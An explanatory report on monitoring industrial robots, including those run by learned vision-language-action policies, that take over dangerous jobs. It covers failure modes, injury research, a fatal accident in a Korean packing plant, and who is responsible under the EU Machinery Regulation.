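# Monitoring AI-driven robots that replace human workers in industry: oversight duties, failure detection and responsibility

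## What changes when a robot takes over a dangerous job

Industrial robots are machines that move objects or tools under automatic control. Factories, warehouses, mines and nuclear sites use them for work that people used to do, and danger has always been one of the reasons. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for inspectors at the US workplace safety regulator, describes them as replacing workers in dangerous or repetitive tasks. Monitoring a robot means noticing when its work is going wrong and stopping it before it hurts somebody. Most robots follow motion programs that engineers wrote line by line. Some newer robots run on an AI model that learned its movements from examples, and these are harder to monitor.

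In die casting, a machine forces molten aluminium into a steel mould. When the mould opens, a foundry worker reaches in with tongs, lifts out a casting at several hundred degrees, inspects it, cools it in a water tank and places it in a press that trims the edges. The worker repeats this for each casting. Unloading hot castings became the first job done by an industrial robot in 1961, when General Motors installed an arm called the Unimate in New Jersey.

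### The machines

The arm at the casting machine is a fixed industrial robot. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), a trade body, follows the international standard in defining such a robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". This is usually a jointed arm on a solid base, with a controller, a gripper or other tool at the end, and a handheld teach pendant that a technician uses to move the arm through its task and store the positions. Because the arm stays in one place, the traditional protection is a fence. Some installations have no fence because the job requires the arm and a worker to interact directly. Even small arms can be dangerous. OSHA warns that robots with a payload of only 3 kilograms can serve in very dangerous applications. Carrying 3 kilograms of hot aluminium would be one example.

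Mobile robots, often working in fleets, carry goods around warehouses and factories, finding their own routes and steering around obstacles. They can drive into someone in any aisle they use. Driverless haul trucks do similar work on mine roads, but the largest weigh several hundred tonnes when loaded and need a long distance to stop.

Inspection robots walk, crawl, fly or roll into reactor buildings, tunnels and tanks, carrying cameras and other instruments. Most push and lift very little, so the failure to worry about is often a missed defect. If a robot passes a crack in a pipe and nobody notices, people will go on relying on the pipe.

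Humanoid robots have two arms and usually two legs, though some roll on wheels. Their makers argue that workplaces already suit the human body. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on whoever is beside it.

### What chooses the movements

It is hard to tell from a robot's shape what controls it. Under remote control, or teleoperation, a person watches a video feed and commands each movement. The operator still makes the judgements but can no longer feel the heat or smell the oil.

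In programmed automation, engineers specify the movements in advance. The casting arm's program might wait for the signal that the mould is open, move to a stored position, close the gripper, check that it holds something, and withdraw. An engineer can read every branch of that program, but someone standing near the arm still can't predict its movements perfectly. OSHA says the motion is predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, but that complex programs contain rare movements that can take people by surprise.

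A learned policy is a model, trained on data, that turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot movements, in place of a hand-written motion program. In one common method people first do the task through the robot by remote control, hundreds or thousands of times, while a computer records what the sensors registered at each moment (*o*) and which movement the person commanded (*a*). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

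maximise over θ: Σ log π_θ(*a* | *o*)

Here π_θ(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the model assigns to movement *a* given sensor readings *o*, and the sum runs over all the recordings. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the casting in the tank". Developers usually build it on a model already trained on large amounts of text and images.

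That formula has no term for a mould, a person or a burn. The ordinary program in a learned policy is a short loop that takes in sensor readings, does arithmetic with θ and sends out movement commands. The loop is the same whether the training went well or badly; only θ differs, and it may hold billions of numbers. An engineer cannot look through them for the one that makes the arm wait until the mould opens, and probably no single number does this.

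The formula also scores the model only on situations in the recordings. If steam fogs the lens or a casting comes out in two pieces, the model still outputs a movement, but nobody has checked that movement. Errors can also compound, because one slightly wrong movement gives the camera a view that no demonstration contained, and the model then has less relevant training data for choosing the next movement. So people find out how a learned policy behaves by running it. A thousand good runs are decent evidence of how it will behave in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave in others.

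Real installations mix the methods. A learned vision system may locate the casting while a written program moves the arm, or a learned policy may run until it gets stuck and a remote operator takes over. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, reports that developers now combine VLAs with world models, which predict what will happen next, and that this makes robots more robust in changing surroundings. The claim about robustness may be right, but the firm gives no test results to support it.

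### How far deployment has got

Most industrial robots are still conventional machines. About 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. The 5 million total does not count arms that run learned policies separately, but vision-language-action models date only from about 2023, and most of the robots are older than that.

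Mobile machines are spreading too. Companies bought 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). In mining, the Chinese supplier Eacon has put its driverless system on more than 1,500 battery-electric trucks (Edstrom, *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*, 2026). Its competitor CiDi has shipped more than 1,900 driverless trucks (Gonzalez, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*, 2026). Both truck figures are the companies' own running totals, so they do not show how many trucks are hauling ore today.

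Humanoid robots are far fewer, and counts of their shipments vary widely. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100. Counterpoint Research counts more than 22,000. Sellers reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) that the market researcher IDC counts close to 25,000. Tao and Zhang report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) that a Chinese industry committee puts China's shipments alone above 40,000.

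How the robots are used after delivery matters more for oversight. IDC estimates that about 70% of the half-year's humanoids went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30%, or about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025. That work includes retail and tourism as well as manufacturing and logistics, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. Counterpoint Research's finer breakdown puts 13% of shipments in manufacturing, 5% in warehousing and logistics, about 19% in service and guidance, and more than 60% in entertainment, research and data production. Some of the entertainment robots also earn money, since China has a rental market for humanoids that perform.

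TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites an estimate from Smart Analytics Global that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. This is hard to reconcile with IDC's and Counterpoint's figures unless "commercial" includes much of what they count as entertainment and data collection. Counterpoint's breakdown is the most useful for industry because it separates factories and warehouses from shops. It implies that roughly 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, some of them surely for trials. At the forecast rate, factories would have installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same time. In the third quarter, Counterpoint's total for the year passed 38,000, but most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places rather than factories, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*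 (2026).

Humanoid robots that work in industry do narrow jobs. Sellers describes Agility Robotics' Digit, which has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic carrying bins) at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, and Figure AI's Figure 02, which spent 11 months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Each did one task in one controlled area. Neither job is dangerous in the way that unloading castings is, so for now the dangerous work mostly goes to robot arms, trucks and remotely operated machines. The International Federation of Robotics says that most current humanoid applications are specialised and often require teleoperation by a person.

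### What leaves with the worker, and who stays

The casting arm takes over the lifting, dipping and placing, but the worker also did things that no job description listed. The worker told maintenance at the break when a pump had begun to whine, and slowed down when a casting needed a harder tug than the day before. If a piece seemed to be missing, the worker stopped and looked before the mould could close on it. If a contractor wandered behind the trim press, the worker shouted.

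A programmed arm does none of this unless somebody has fitted a sensor and written a response. Detecting a missing piece is fairly easy, because a camera or a scale can check each casting at a known point. Odd noises are harder, since nobody can list them all beforehand. Stopping when unsure may be the hardest, because a written program has no measure of doubt beyond the checks its engineers thought of, and a basic learned policy outputs a movement for any image, familiar or not. An employer who wants to keep these functions has to list them, which the departing workers are best able to do, and assign each one to a sensor, a piece of software or a person.

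The robot removes a person from the routine danger, which is a real gain, but people still work near it. Technicians service the arm, and someone has to free a jammed casting. A programmer teaching the robot with a teach pendant may stand within the arm's reach, where, as OSHA points out, activating the wrong function can injure them. Cleaners, forklift drivers and contractors pass by, and some of them know nothing about the machine. The remaining work also changes. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes mines that are redefining roles and retraining workers as driverless fleets spread. One of the new roles is the supervisor, who is responsible for watching one or more autonomous machines, usually remotely, and for intervening.

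### Three layers of oversight

The robot makers' trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, says in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) that AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex and more necessary. On a working site, that oversight has three layers, each with a different job.

Safety functions are the parts of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. At the casting machine, one safety function stops the arm when somebody opens the gate in the fence. It responds within a fraction of a second to a simple measurement and does not check whether the casting is whole.

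An execution monitor is software that checks whether a robot's task is going as intended while the robot works. It might compare the weight in the gripper, the camera image and the time taken with those of normal runs. It can raise false alarms or miss failures. Even if it performs well in a demonstration, it is not a safety function unless it is certified as one.

The human supervisor is slower than either layer but can use information that neither measures, for example that the maintenance crew changed the mould that morning.

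Suppose part of a casting sticks in the mould. The gate is shut and nobody is near, so the safety functions are not triggered. The execution monitor detects that the gripper is holding too little weight, pauses the cycle and raises an alarm. The supervisor, who may be watching several machines from a control room, checks the camera, decides against a restart and sends a technician. The safety functions now matter because a person is about to enter. Before reaching into the mould, the technician also carries out a lockout, cutting the machine's energy sources and physically locking them off. If the monitor had missed the light casting, the mould would have closed on the fragment, and no worker would have been beside it to give a warning.

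A learned policy makes the arm harder to monitor. The arm might go back and pull at the fragment, a movement no engineer programmed, instead of withdrawing along its stored path. This could be a sensible recovery, or it could wreck the mould, and a monitor that only compares the arm's path with a normal run cannot distinguish between the two.

### Manufacturer, integrator and employer

Three parties, each with different legal duties, determine how well these layers work. The manufacturer specifies the robot's reach, load and stopping behaviour. The integrator builds the robot into a working installation, which at the foundry means choosing a gripper that holds hot metal, placing the fence and connecting the arm to the casting machine. The employer runs the installation, trains the technicians, keeps the sensors clean and decides how many machines one supervisor must watch.

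The roles can overlap, and OSHA notes that some manufacturers and some employers do the integration themselves. Renting complicates the roles further, because the company that owns a robot may have nobody on the site. The International Federation of Robotics says this rental model, called robots-as-a-service, is already the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States. When a robot's policy is learned, several parties may also have shaped its behaviour. If the casting arm pulls at a stuck fragment, the manufacturer may have trained the original model, the integrator may have recorded the demonstrations, and the employer's own foundry workers may have operated the controls, pulling at stuck castings as they always had.

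## How these robots fail and whom they hurt

When a robot arm takes over the unloading of hot castings, fewer people should burn or crush their hands. Most studies that looked for a drop in injuries across whole regions found one, though some groups of workers did not benefit. Nearly all the evidence concerns conventional machines, and the data mostly end by 2020, about three years before vision-language-action models appeared.

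### Injury rates where robots spread

Simply comparing factories that have robots with factories that don't would be misleading, because dangerous plants have more reason to buy them. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, compared commuting zones instead, which are areas of the United States where most residents also work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the industries it already had in 1990:

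robot exposure of a zone = Σ (industry's share of the zone's workers × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

The sum covers all industries. A zone full of car plants in 1990 counts as highly exposed once carmakers buy robots, regardless of what the managers of its own plants decided. The researchers compared exposure with OSHA's injury records for 2005 to 2011. An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation) reduced annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution*, by the same team, puts the saving at roughly $1.69 billion a year.

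Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, applied a similar method to federal disability insurance. Between 2004 and 2016, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents, with the largest drop among people aged 55 to 64. Applications are an indirect measure of injury, since people also apply when jobs are scarce, but employment did not fall in the zones with more robots. A bigger limitation is that carmakers took 81% of new US industrial robots in that period, so the study largely compares places that make cars with places that don't. The same is probably true of the injury study. Both are decent evidence about welding and heavy lifting in car plants but weak evidence about warehouses or mines.

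European results are similar, with conditions. Filomena and Principe (2025), in *Robot Adoption and Occupational Health*, found that robots reduced fatal and non-fatal accidents in Italy between 2008 and 2018, mainly among men. De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic (2025), in *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, estimated that 10% more robots meant 1.96% fewer injuries in Europe but only 0.066% fewer deaths. The benefit appeared only in high-tech sectors and in countries where workers have strong protections. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* lists Finland, Denmark and Belgium among the countries that benefit, and Poland, Hungary and Greece among those that don't. Perhaps strong unions stop employers from using robots to make everyone else work faster, but a comparison of countries can't establish that.

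The largest claimed effect comes from China, where the robot stock grew almost sixfold between 2013 and 2019 while serious workplace accidents fell by about 82%. VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025) credits robots with a 68.5% reduction in accidents and a 71% decline in deaths. The figure for deaths is hard to accept as it stands, because the fatality rate fell by only 51% over those years. It may mean that robots account for 71% of that fall. Its separate survey evidence shows a more modest effect, with a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure lowering a worker's probability of injury by 2.25 percentage points.

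Workers' health can also get worse even when a plant has fewer accidents. Gihleb and colleagues found that drug and alcohol deaths and mental health problems rose in US zones with more robots, but they found no significant effect on mental health in Germany, where robots did not cause disruptive job losses. The Rockwool Foundation's *Industrial robots cause fewer occupational injuries, but more stress in the workplace* (2024) reports both effects in Denmark. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* reports worse self-rated health and slightly more chronic illness among manufacturing workers in regions where robots spread.

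### Warehouses and the pace of work

Machines in Amazon's robotic warehouses spare workers much of the heavy lifting and long-distance walking. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) found that these warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones than Amazon's traditional warehouses. The sample covered more than 140 US sites from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

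George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) defines a severe injury as one that makes somebody miss work, such as a broken bone. A non-severe injury, often a sprain or a repetitive-motion problem, may put the worker on light duty without any days off. Robots reduce severe injuries by 40% and increase non-severe ones by 77%, so total injuries rise if the traditional warehouse had more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones.

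The pace of work explains at least part of the rise. Workers at robotic sites wrote online that the job was less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as colleagues elsewhere. Non-severe injuries increased most during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. An employer who tracks only lost workdays would conclude that the robots had made work safer and overlook the strained wrists and backs.

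Other counts appear to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union-backed coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% higher than at its other sites. Much of the disagreement may come from the coalition counting injuries that lead to light duty as serious, while Burtch and colleagues class them as non-severe. Brookings adds that the robotic sites may have been riskier to begin with.

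### Counting the people robots hurt

The regional studies count every injury, including those with no robot nearby. Injuries that involve robots are harder to find because US injury data have no standard code for them. For *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the descriptions in the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches to check that a robot was involved.

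Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. Six deaths involved robots at die-casting and injection-moulding machines, more than for any other type he could report. These robots closely resemble the foundry arm. Most of the victims worked for large manufacturers, especially carmakers and their suppliers.

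This is a small number beside the roughly 5,000 people who die of work injuries in the United States each year. It also barely grew, from 19 deaths in the first 13 years to 22 in the second, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot probably fell, although Layne gives no rate. Deaths have continued since. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024, nine of them fatal. One of the nine people died of natural causes, and two of the other fatal entries have titles about machine rollers and a wind-up machine. A keyword search without Layne's second reading can therefore overcount.

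*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) covers 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 that caused severe but mostly nonfatal injuries, drawn from the reports US employers must send OSHA after an amputation or hospital admission. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly resulted in broken legs and feet.

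The largest and newest set of US robot-related injury claims comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved no more than seven days off work. The annual number fell by 51% over the period, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%. They suggest that safety standards and better technology helped. This is plausible, but Ohio also lost many manufacturing jobs in those years, and the study doesn't calculate claims per robot or per person working near robots.

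Six claims for permanent total disability made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or loading workpieces, rather than from being hit by a robot. In almost a fifth of all claims, the robot had no power at the time. The researchers classed three-quarters of the claims as collaborative work with a robot arm. This category includes applications such as welding and material handling, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of the injuries came from the newer arms built to share a workspace with people.

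In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. All such counts are likely to be low. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites estimates that administrative databases miss up to 70% of all occupational injuries, and a keyword search can also miss a robot injury if the report doesn't include the word "robot". None of these datasets distinguishes robots controlled by learned policies from those running ordinary programs. Layne thought most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots.

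### Why the remaining injuries gather around maintenance

A hypothetical foundry has ten injuries a year, nine from unloading castings and one from maintenance. A robot arm cuts the unloading injuries to one, but maintenance injuries double to two because there is more machinery to service. The total falls from ten to three, and maintenance now accounts for two-thirds of the injuries instead of a tenth. If the number of technicians hasn't changed, each faces twice the risk.

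*Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025) linked Norwegian manufacturers' robot imports to the sick-leave records of individual workers. After robots arrived, injuries rose only among technical staff, and most among maintenance engineers. Sick leave rose more widely, by about 1.7 days on average. It rose by about 5 days for blue-collar workers with routine tasks, whose extra leave was for muscle and joint problems.

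The deaths Layne studied fit the pattern. At least 24 of the 41 people died while somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. The records give the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. Part of that rise may come from more detailed records, because from 2011 the census gave investigators much more room for their descriptions, and the earlier records often omit even the type of robot.

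When a robot jams, a technician goes inside the fence with a machine that has stopped in an unusual position and may still have compressed air in its lines. The blockage may be the only thing holding the machine still. OSHA's manual describes a service worker who cleaned a light-beam reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent its normal signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck him. OSHA names over-familiarity as the most common human error and also warns about pressure to restart production. Colleagues can also restart a machine while someone is inside. 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reports that this happened at a South Korean food plant in September 2026, when a palletising robot fatally crushed a contractor whom nobody had noticed.

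Temporary workers and cleaners are at risk as well as technicians. In Ohio, temporary agency workers in manufacturing filed 98 of the claims. They often know little about the site and have had little safety training. Janitors and cleaners filed another 22.

Small failures therefore matter more than they seem to. Suppose the casting arm runs one cycle a minute for 16 hours a day, or 960 cycles. If it succeeds 99% of the time and each failure needs a person to clear it, technicians enter the cell about ten times a day. A learned policy that never hits anybody but often drops or misplaces castings could still lead to injuries, because people would have to enter the cell more often.

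### A person not detected

Many conventional robots cannot detect people. Their designers relied on a fence to keep people out, so the arm follows the same path whether or not somebody is in the way. Mobile robots have sensors, but each covers only certain heights and angles, and dirt or a stack of pallets can block it. A camera system that learned to recognise people from examples may miss somebody who is crouching or half hidden.

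In 2015 a driverless forklift at a US water-bottling company stopped and sounded its alarm because something was in its path. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues report in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that investigators believe a warehouse worker bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic, without first putting the vehicle into emergency stop. He was outside the area the sensor covered, so once the plastic was gone, the sensor registered a clear path. The forklift resumed work and the forks came down on him.

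An observer may see nothing wrong with the robot, because it is moving normally and only the person is out of place. Hands are especially easy to miss, because a sensor that reliably detects a torso may not register fingers reaching past a guard. Sanders and colleagues therefore call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual hands and feet.

A remote-controlled machine can still injure an operator who stands beside it. Schoonover and colleagues describe a man who was moving a demolition robot's power cable when he bumped the controller on his waist against the machine. The robot carried out the resulting command and pinned him against a wall. A robot arm controlled by a learned policy might slow down near a person's hand, keep moving or reach towards it, depending on its training data.

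### A scene unlike the training data

A learned policy may fail after a change that looks trivial to a person, such as a camera bracket being knocked during cleaning. The arm may hesitate or circle, or it may move smoothly to a point ten centimetres from the casting. The smooth failure is harder for an observer to spot because the arm seems to be working correctly until the gripper closes.

Researchers have measured this on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects such as bowls and boxes. Good VLAs complete more than 90% of the standard tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instruction, among other conditions. Modest changes to the camera or the starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%. Changes in lighting usually reduced success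 less.

Rewording the instruction also made little difference. Further tests suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore the instruction and do whatever the scene had called for in training. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, their positions and the instructions, and models that had scored over 90% fell to zero. Some went on making the same grasp after the researchers had replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and their movements didn't change when the instructions were garbled. So a foundry worker who types "leave the fragment in the mould" can't count on the arm to leave it there.

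These were 2025 models in a simulator, and newer ones may perform better. Fei and colleagues got much better results by training on more varied scenes. The drops in performance also can't be read as injury rates, since a simulated arm can't injure anyone. On a real site, the danger is greatest just after something has changed, such as a new product or a moved lamp. The people at risk are those standing close to see how the robot performs and those who go in to clear up.

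### A dropped or wrongly gripped load

A gripper can lose its load because its air pressure fails, a pad wears out or the load is heavier than expected. It can also grip too hard or in the wrong place. The warning signs are a load that tilts, slips or swings, but a sudden release may give no warning. A fast-moving robot throws the load it loses, so people well beyond the arm's reach are at risk. OSHA lists parts flying out of a gripper, and broken grinding wheels and other tools, as separate hazards.

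The contents of a load matter as much as its weight. In December 2018 an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a nine-ounce can of bear repellent, releasing a concentrated form of the irritant used in pepper spray. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and medics treated 30 more at the scene, according to the incident record in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Most of those affected can't have been near the machine. The record lists the case as an AI incident but doesn't identify the machine's maker or establish whether a learned model contributed to the accident.

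### A task wrongly judged complete

A conventional program usually treats a task as complete when it reaches the last step or receives a particular signal. If a sensor sticks, the program may register a full gripper when the casting is still in the mould. A learned policy may have no explicit test for completion, or it may rely on a second model that compares the final image with examples of success. The second model can be wrong for the same reasons as the policy, for instance when steam fogs the camera they share.

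A robot can leave a bolt loose or a piece missing and still start its next cycle normally, so an observer has to check the product to notice the error. The people at risk are therefore often further down the line, such as a press operator who receives a broken casting, or off the site, such as the driver of a car with a bad weld. An inspection robot can fail in the same way by logging a pipe as checked when its camera was pointing at the wall beside it. Execution monitors are meant to catch such errors while the robot works.

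### Lost position or lost contact

Mobile robots estimate their position by comparing their sensor readings with a map, or by measuring their distance from reflectors on the walls. Dust on a lens, wheels slipping on a wet floor or a relocated row of pallets can make this estimate wrong. The robot may then stop for no visible reason, turn back and forth, or drive smoothly but half a metre to one side of the correct route. Pedestrians in the aisles and people working beside the route are the most exposed. A fixed arm can also lose its position after a collision or a fault in the sensors that measure its joint angles.

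Rough ground makes this worse outdoors. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) includes a risk assessment for a mobile robot on a work site that gives obstacles on the ground a score of 6, compared with 3 for both dust on the robot and a robot that cannot stop. Obstacles can score higher than a robot that cannot stop because the assessment covers how often people meet a hazard and how easily they can avoid it, as well as the harm it can do, and workers on such a site face bad ground all the time.

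When a remotely operated robot loses contact, the operator's picture freezes or commands stop working. Radio interference, thick walls and damaged cables can all cause this. If the robot keeps carrying out its last command, it endangers anyone in its way. If it stops, it may block a mine road or be stranded in a contaminated room. Someone may then have to go in and retrieve it, although the robot was there so that people would not have to enter.

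### A fall

A humanoid can fall because it slips, trips, carries an awkward load or loses power to a joint. It may stagger or take several quick steps first, but a motor failure can bring it down with almost no warning. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres releases about 600 joules, slightly more than a 20-kilogram sack falling three metres. People within a body length of the robot are most at risk, including anyone who instinctively tries to catch it.

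Falling machinery is an old hazard that doesn't depend on AI. OSHA warns that a ruptured hydraulic line can let a fixed robot arm drop onto a worker. There are no useful injury statistics for humanoids, since the main US datasets end in 2022 or earlier, when few humanoids were at work. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most dealt with physical safety, including ways to handle falls and hardware failures. He judges that safety standards lag behind the technology.

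### Robots that block each other

Two warehouse robots can block each other when one occupies an aisle and needs the crossing ahead, while the other occupies the crossing and needs the aisle. Each waits for the other to move. Other robots then queue behind them, and soon a whole area can be at a standstill although every machine is working correctly. Fleet software normally prevents this by reserving stretches of floor in advance, but a dropped box or a robot with a flat battery can disrupt the plan.

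When one robot blocks others, the control room sees a growing queue. This may not trigger an alarm, because waiting is a normal state for a robot. Anyone who walks in to move the blocking robot by hand is at risk, because the others may all start moving once it is out of the way, some of them from behind the person.

Fixed robot arms can interfere with each other where their working areas overlap. OSHA points out that a technician servicing one robot may be within reach of a neighbouring robot that is still running. Dealing correctly with the first robot may therefore not be enough to keep the technician safe.

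### A changed or corrupted program

A robot's behaviour can change suddenly because somebody edited the program, loaded the wrong version or altered a speed setting. Software faults, electrical interference and network intruders can also change it. OSHA describes a case in which everything works as designed, but one program calls another that uses a different speed or position, and a worker inside the robot's area doesn't expect the change.

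An observer notices a familiar machine moving in an unfamiliar way, such as swinging faster or taking a new route back to its rest position. Experienced workers may be in more danger than newcomers, because they have learned where they can safely stand, and a changed program can make those places unsafe.

Retraining a learned policy can change movements that nobody meant to change. The arm may handle broken castings better but also start approaching the water tank from a new side, which people discover only when it happens.

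### The death at the packing plant

In November 2023 a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong county, South Korea, killed an employee of a company that installs industrial robots. He had come to check whether the robot was working properly. Its arms gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. Headlines said the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables.

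Police gave a different account in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The head of investigations at the local police station said the machine had no advanced AI and simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Another official said its sensors were meant to identify boxes, and that security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands. This probably triggered the arms. The official said the robot clearly had not confused a person with a box, because it "wasn't a very sophisticated machine".

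The robot apparently detected only boxes and could not tell them from people, so it may have responded to an actual box rather than mistaken the man for one. When police gave this account, they had not settled the cause and were still investigating possible defects and human error. But the circumstances resemble the maintenance deaths in Layne's records much more than a failure of artificial intelligence, because a technician was close to a live machine outside normal production. Earlier the same year, a robot at a car-parts factory in Gunsan crushed and seriously injured another worker who was examining it.

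Misunderstanding the cause of the accident leads to the wrong repair. The plant might need better image recognition if the robot had misidentified the man. But if the box in his hands set off the arms, even perfect recognition of boxes would not have saved him. A gate that stopped the arms when he came within reach would have protected him whatever he was carrying.

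## What the law requires of manufacturers and employers

In the European Union, product law makes the manufacturer or integrator responsible for building a gate that stops a robot's arms when a person comes within reach. Once the robot is in use, workplace-safety law makes the employer responsible for ensuring that a technician doesn't walk in while it is running. The United States puts nearly all of both duties on the employer.

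*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is the main EU product law for robots. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Machines that manufacturers lawfully put on the market before that date can stay there, so for years most robots in European factories will never have had to meet the new rules. The Regulation exempts machines at nuclear sites only if they are specially designed or installed and their compliance might undermine nuclear safety.

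### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer must assess a machine's risks before selling it or putting it to use. It must first try to remove each hazard through design, then guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training. It therefore cannot replace a fence with a line in the manual saying that the robot cannot detect people. The manufacturer must also compile a technical file, keep it for at least ten years, sign a declaration that the machine meets the safety requirements in Annex III, and attach the CE mark. If the manufacturer later has reason to believe that the machine does not meet the requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine, and warn the authorities if people are at risk.

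The foundry's robot cell can have several manufacturers in this legal sense. An arm sold without a gripper or a specific task is usually "partly completed machinery", and its maker supplies assembly instructions and a more limited declaration. The integrator is the manufacturer of the complete installation. A foundry that builds the cell for its own use has the same duties as an integrator, according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) of the European Union's adopted *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023).

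An employer can also become a manufacturer by making a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not plan for, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for significant new protection. For example, the foundry might retrain its arm to serve a second press, bringing the arm close to a walkway. If the foundry then has to add a light curtain and alter the safety controls, it takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machinery affected. If the retraining only changes the arm's path inside the same fence, the foundry probably doesn't take on those duties, however different the movements look. Even a small change to the model can be a substantial modification if it creates a need for significant new protection.

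### Limits and records

Under Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, a hardware fault or logic error in a machine's control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, whether the system is conventional or learned. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning.

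Stricter rules cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct them to keep them safe. The limit on movement space is geometric, so an independent system can stop an arm that crosses it. The limit on the task is harder to enforce. If a robot running a learned policy goes back and pulls at a fragment stuck in the mould, whether it is still "unloading castings" depends on how the manufacturer worded the task, which gives manufacturers a reason to word it broadly.

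The section also requires two kinds of record:

- **Five years.** Every control system must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software that anyone uploads after the machine is sold or first used. The log must remain available for five years after each upload.
- **One year.** A machine with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on how its software-based safety systems reach their decisions. This data must last for one year after collection.

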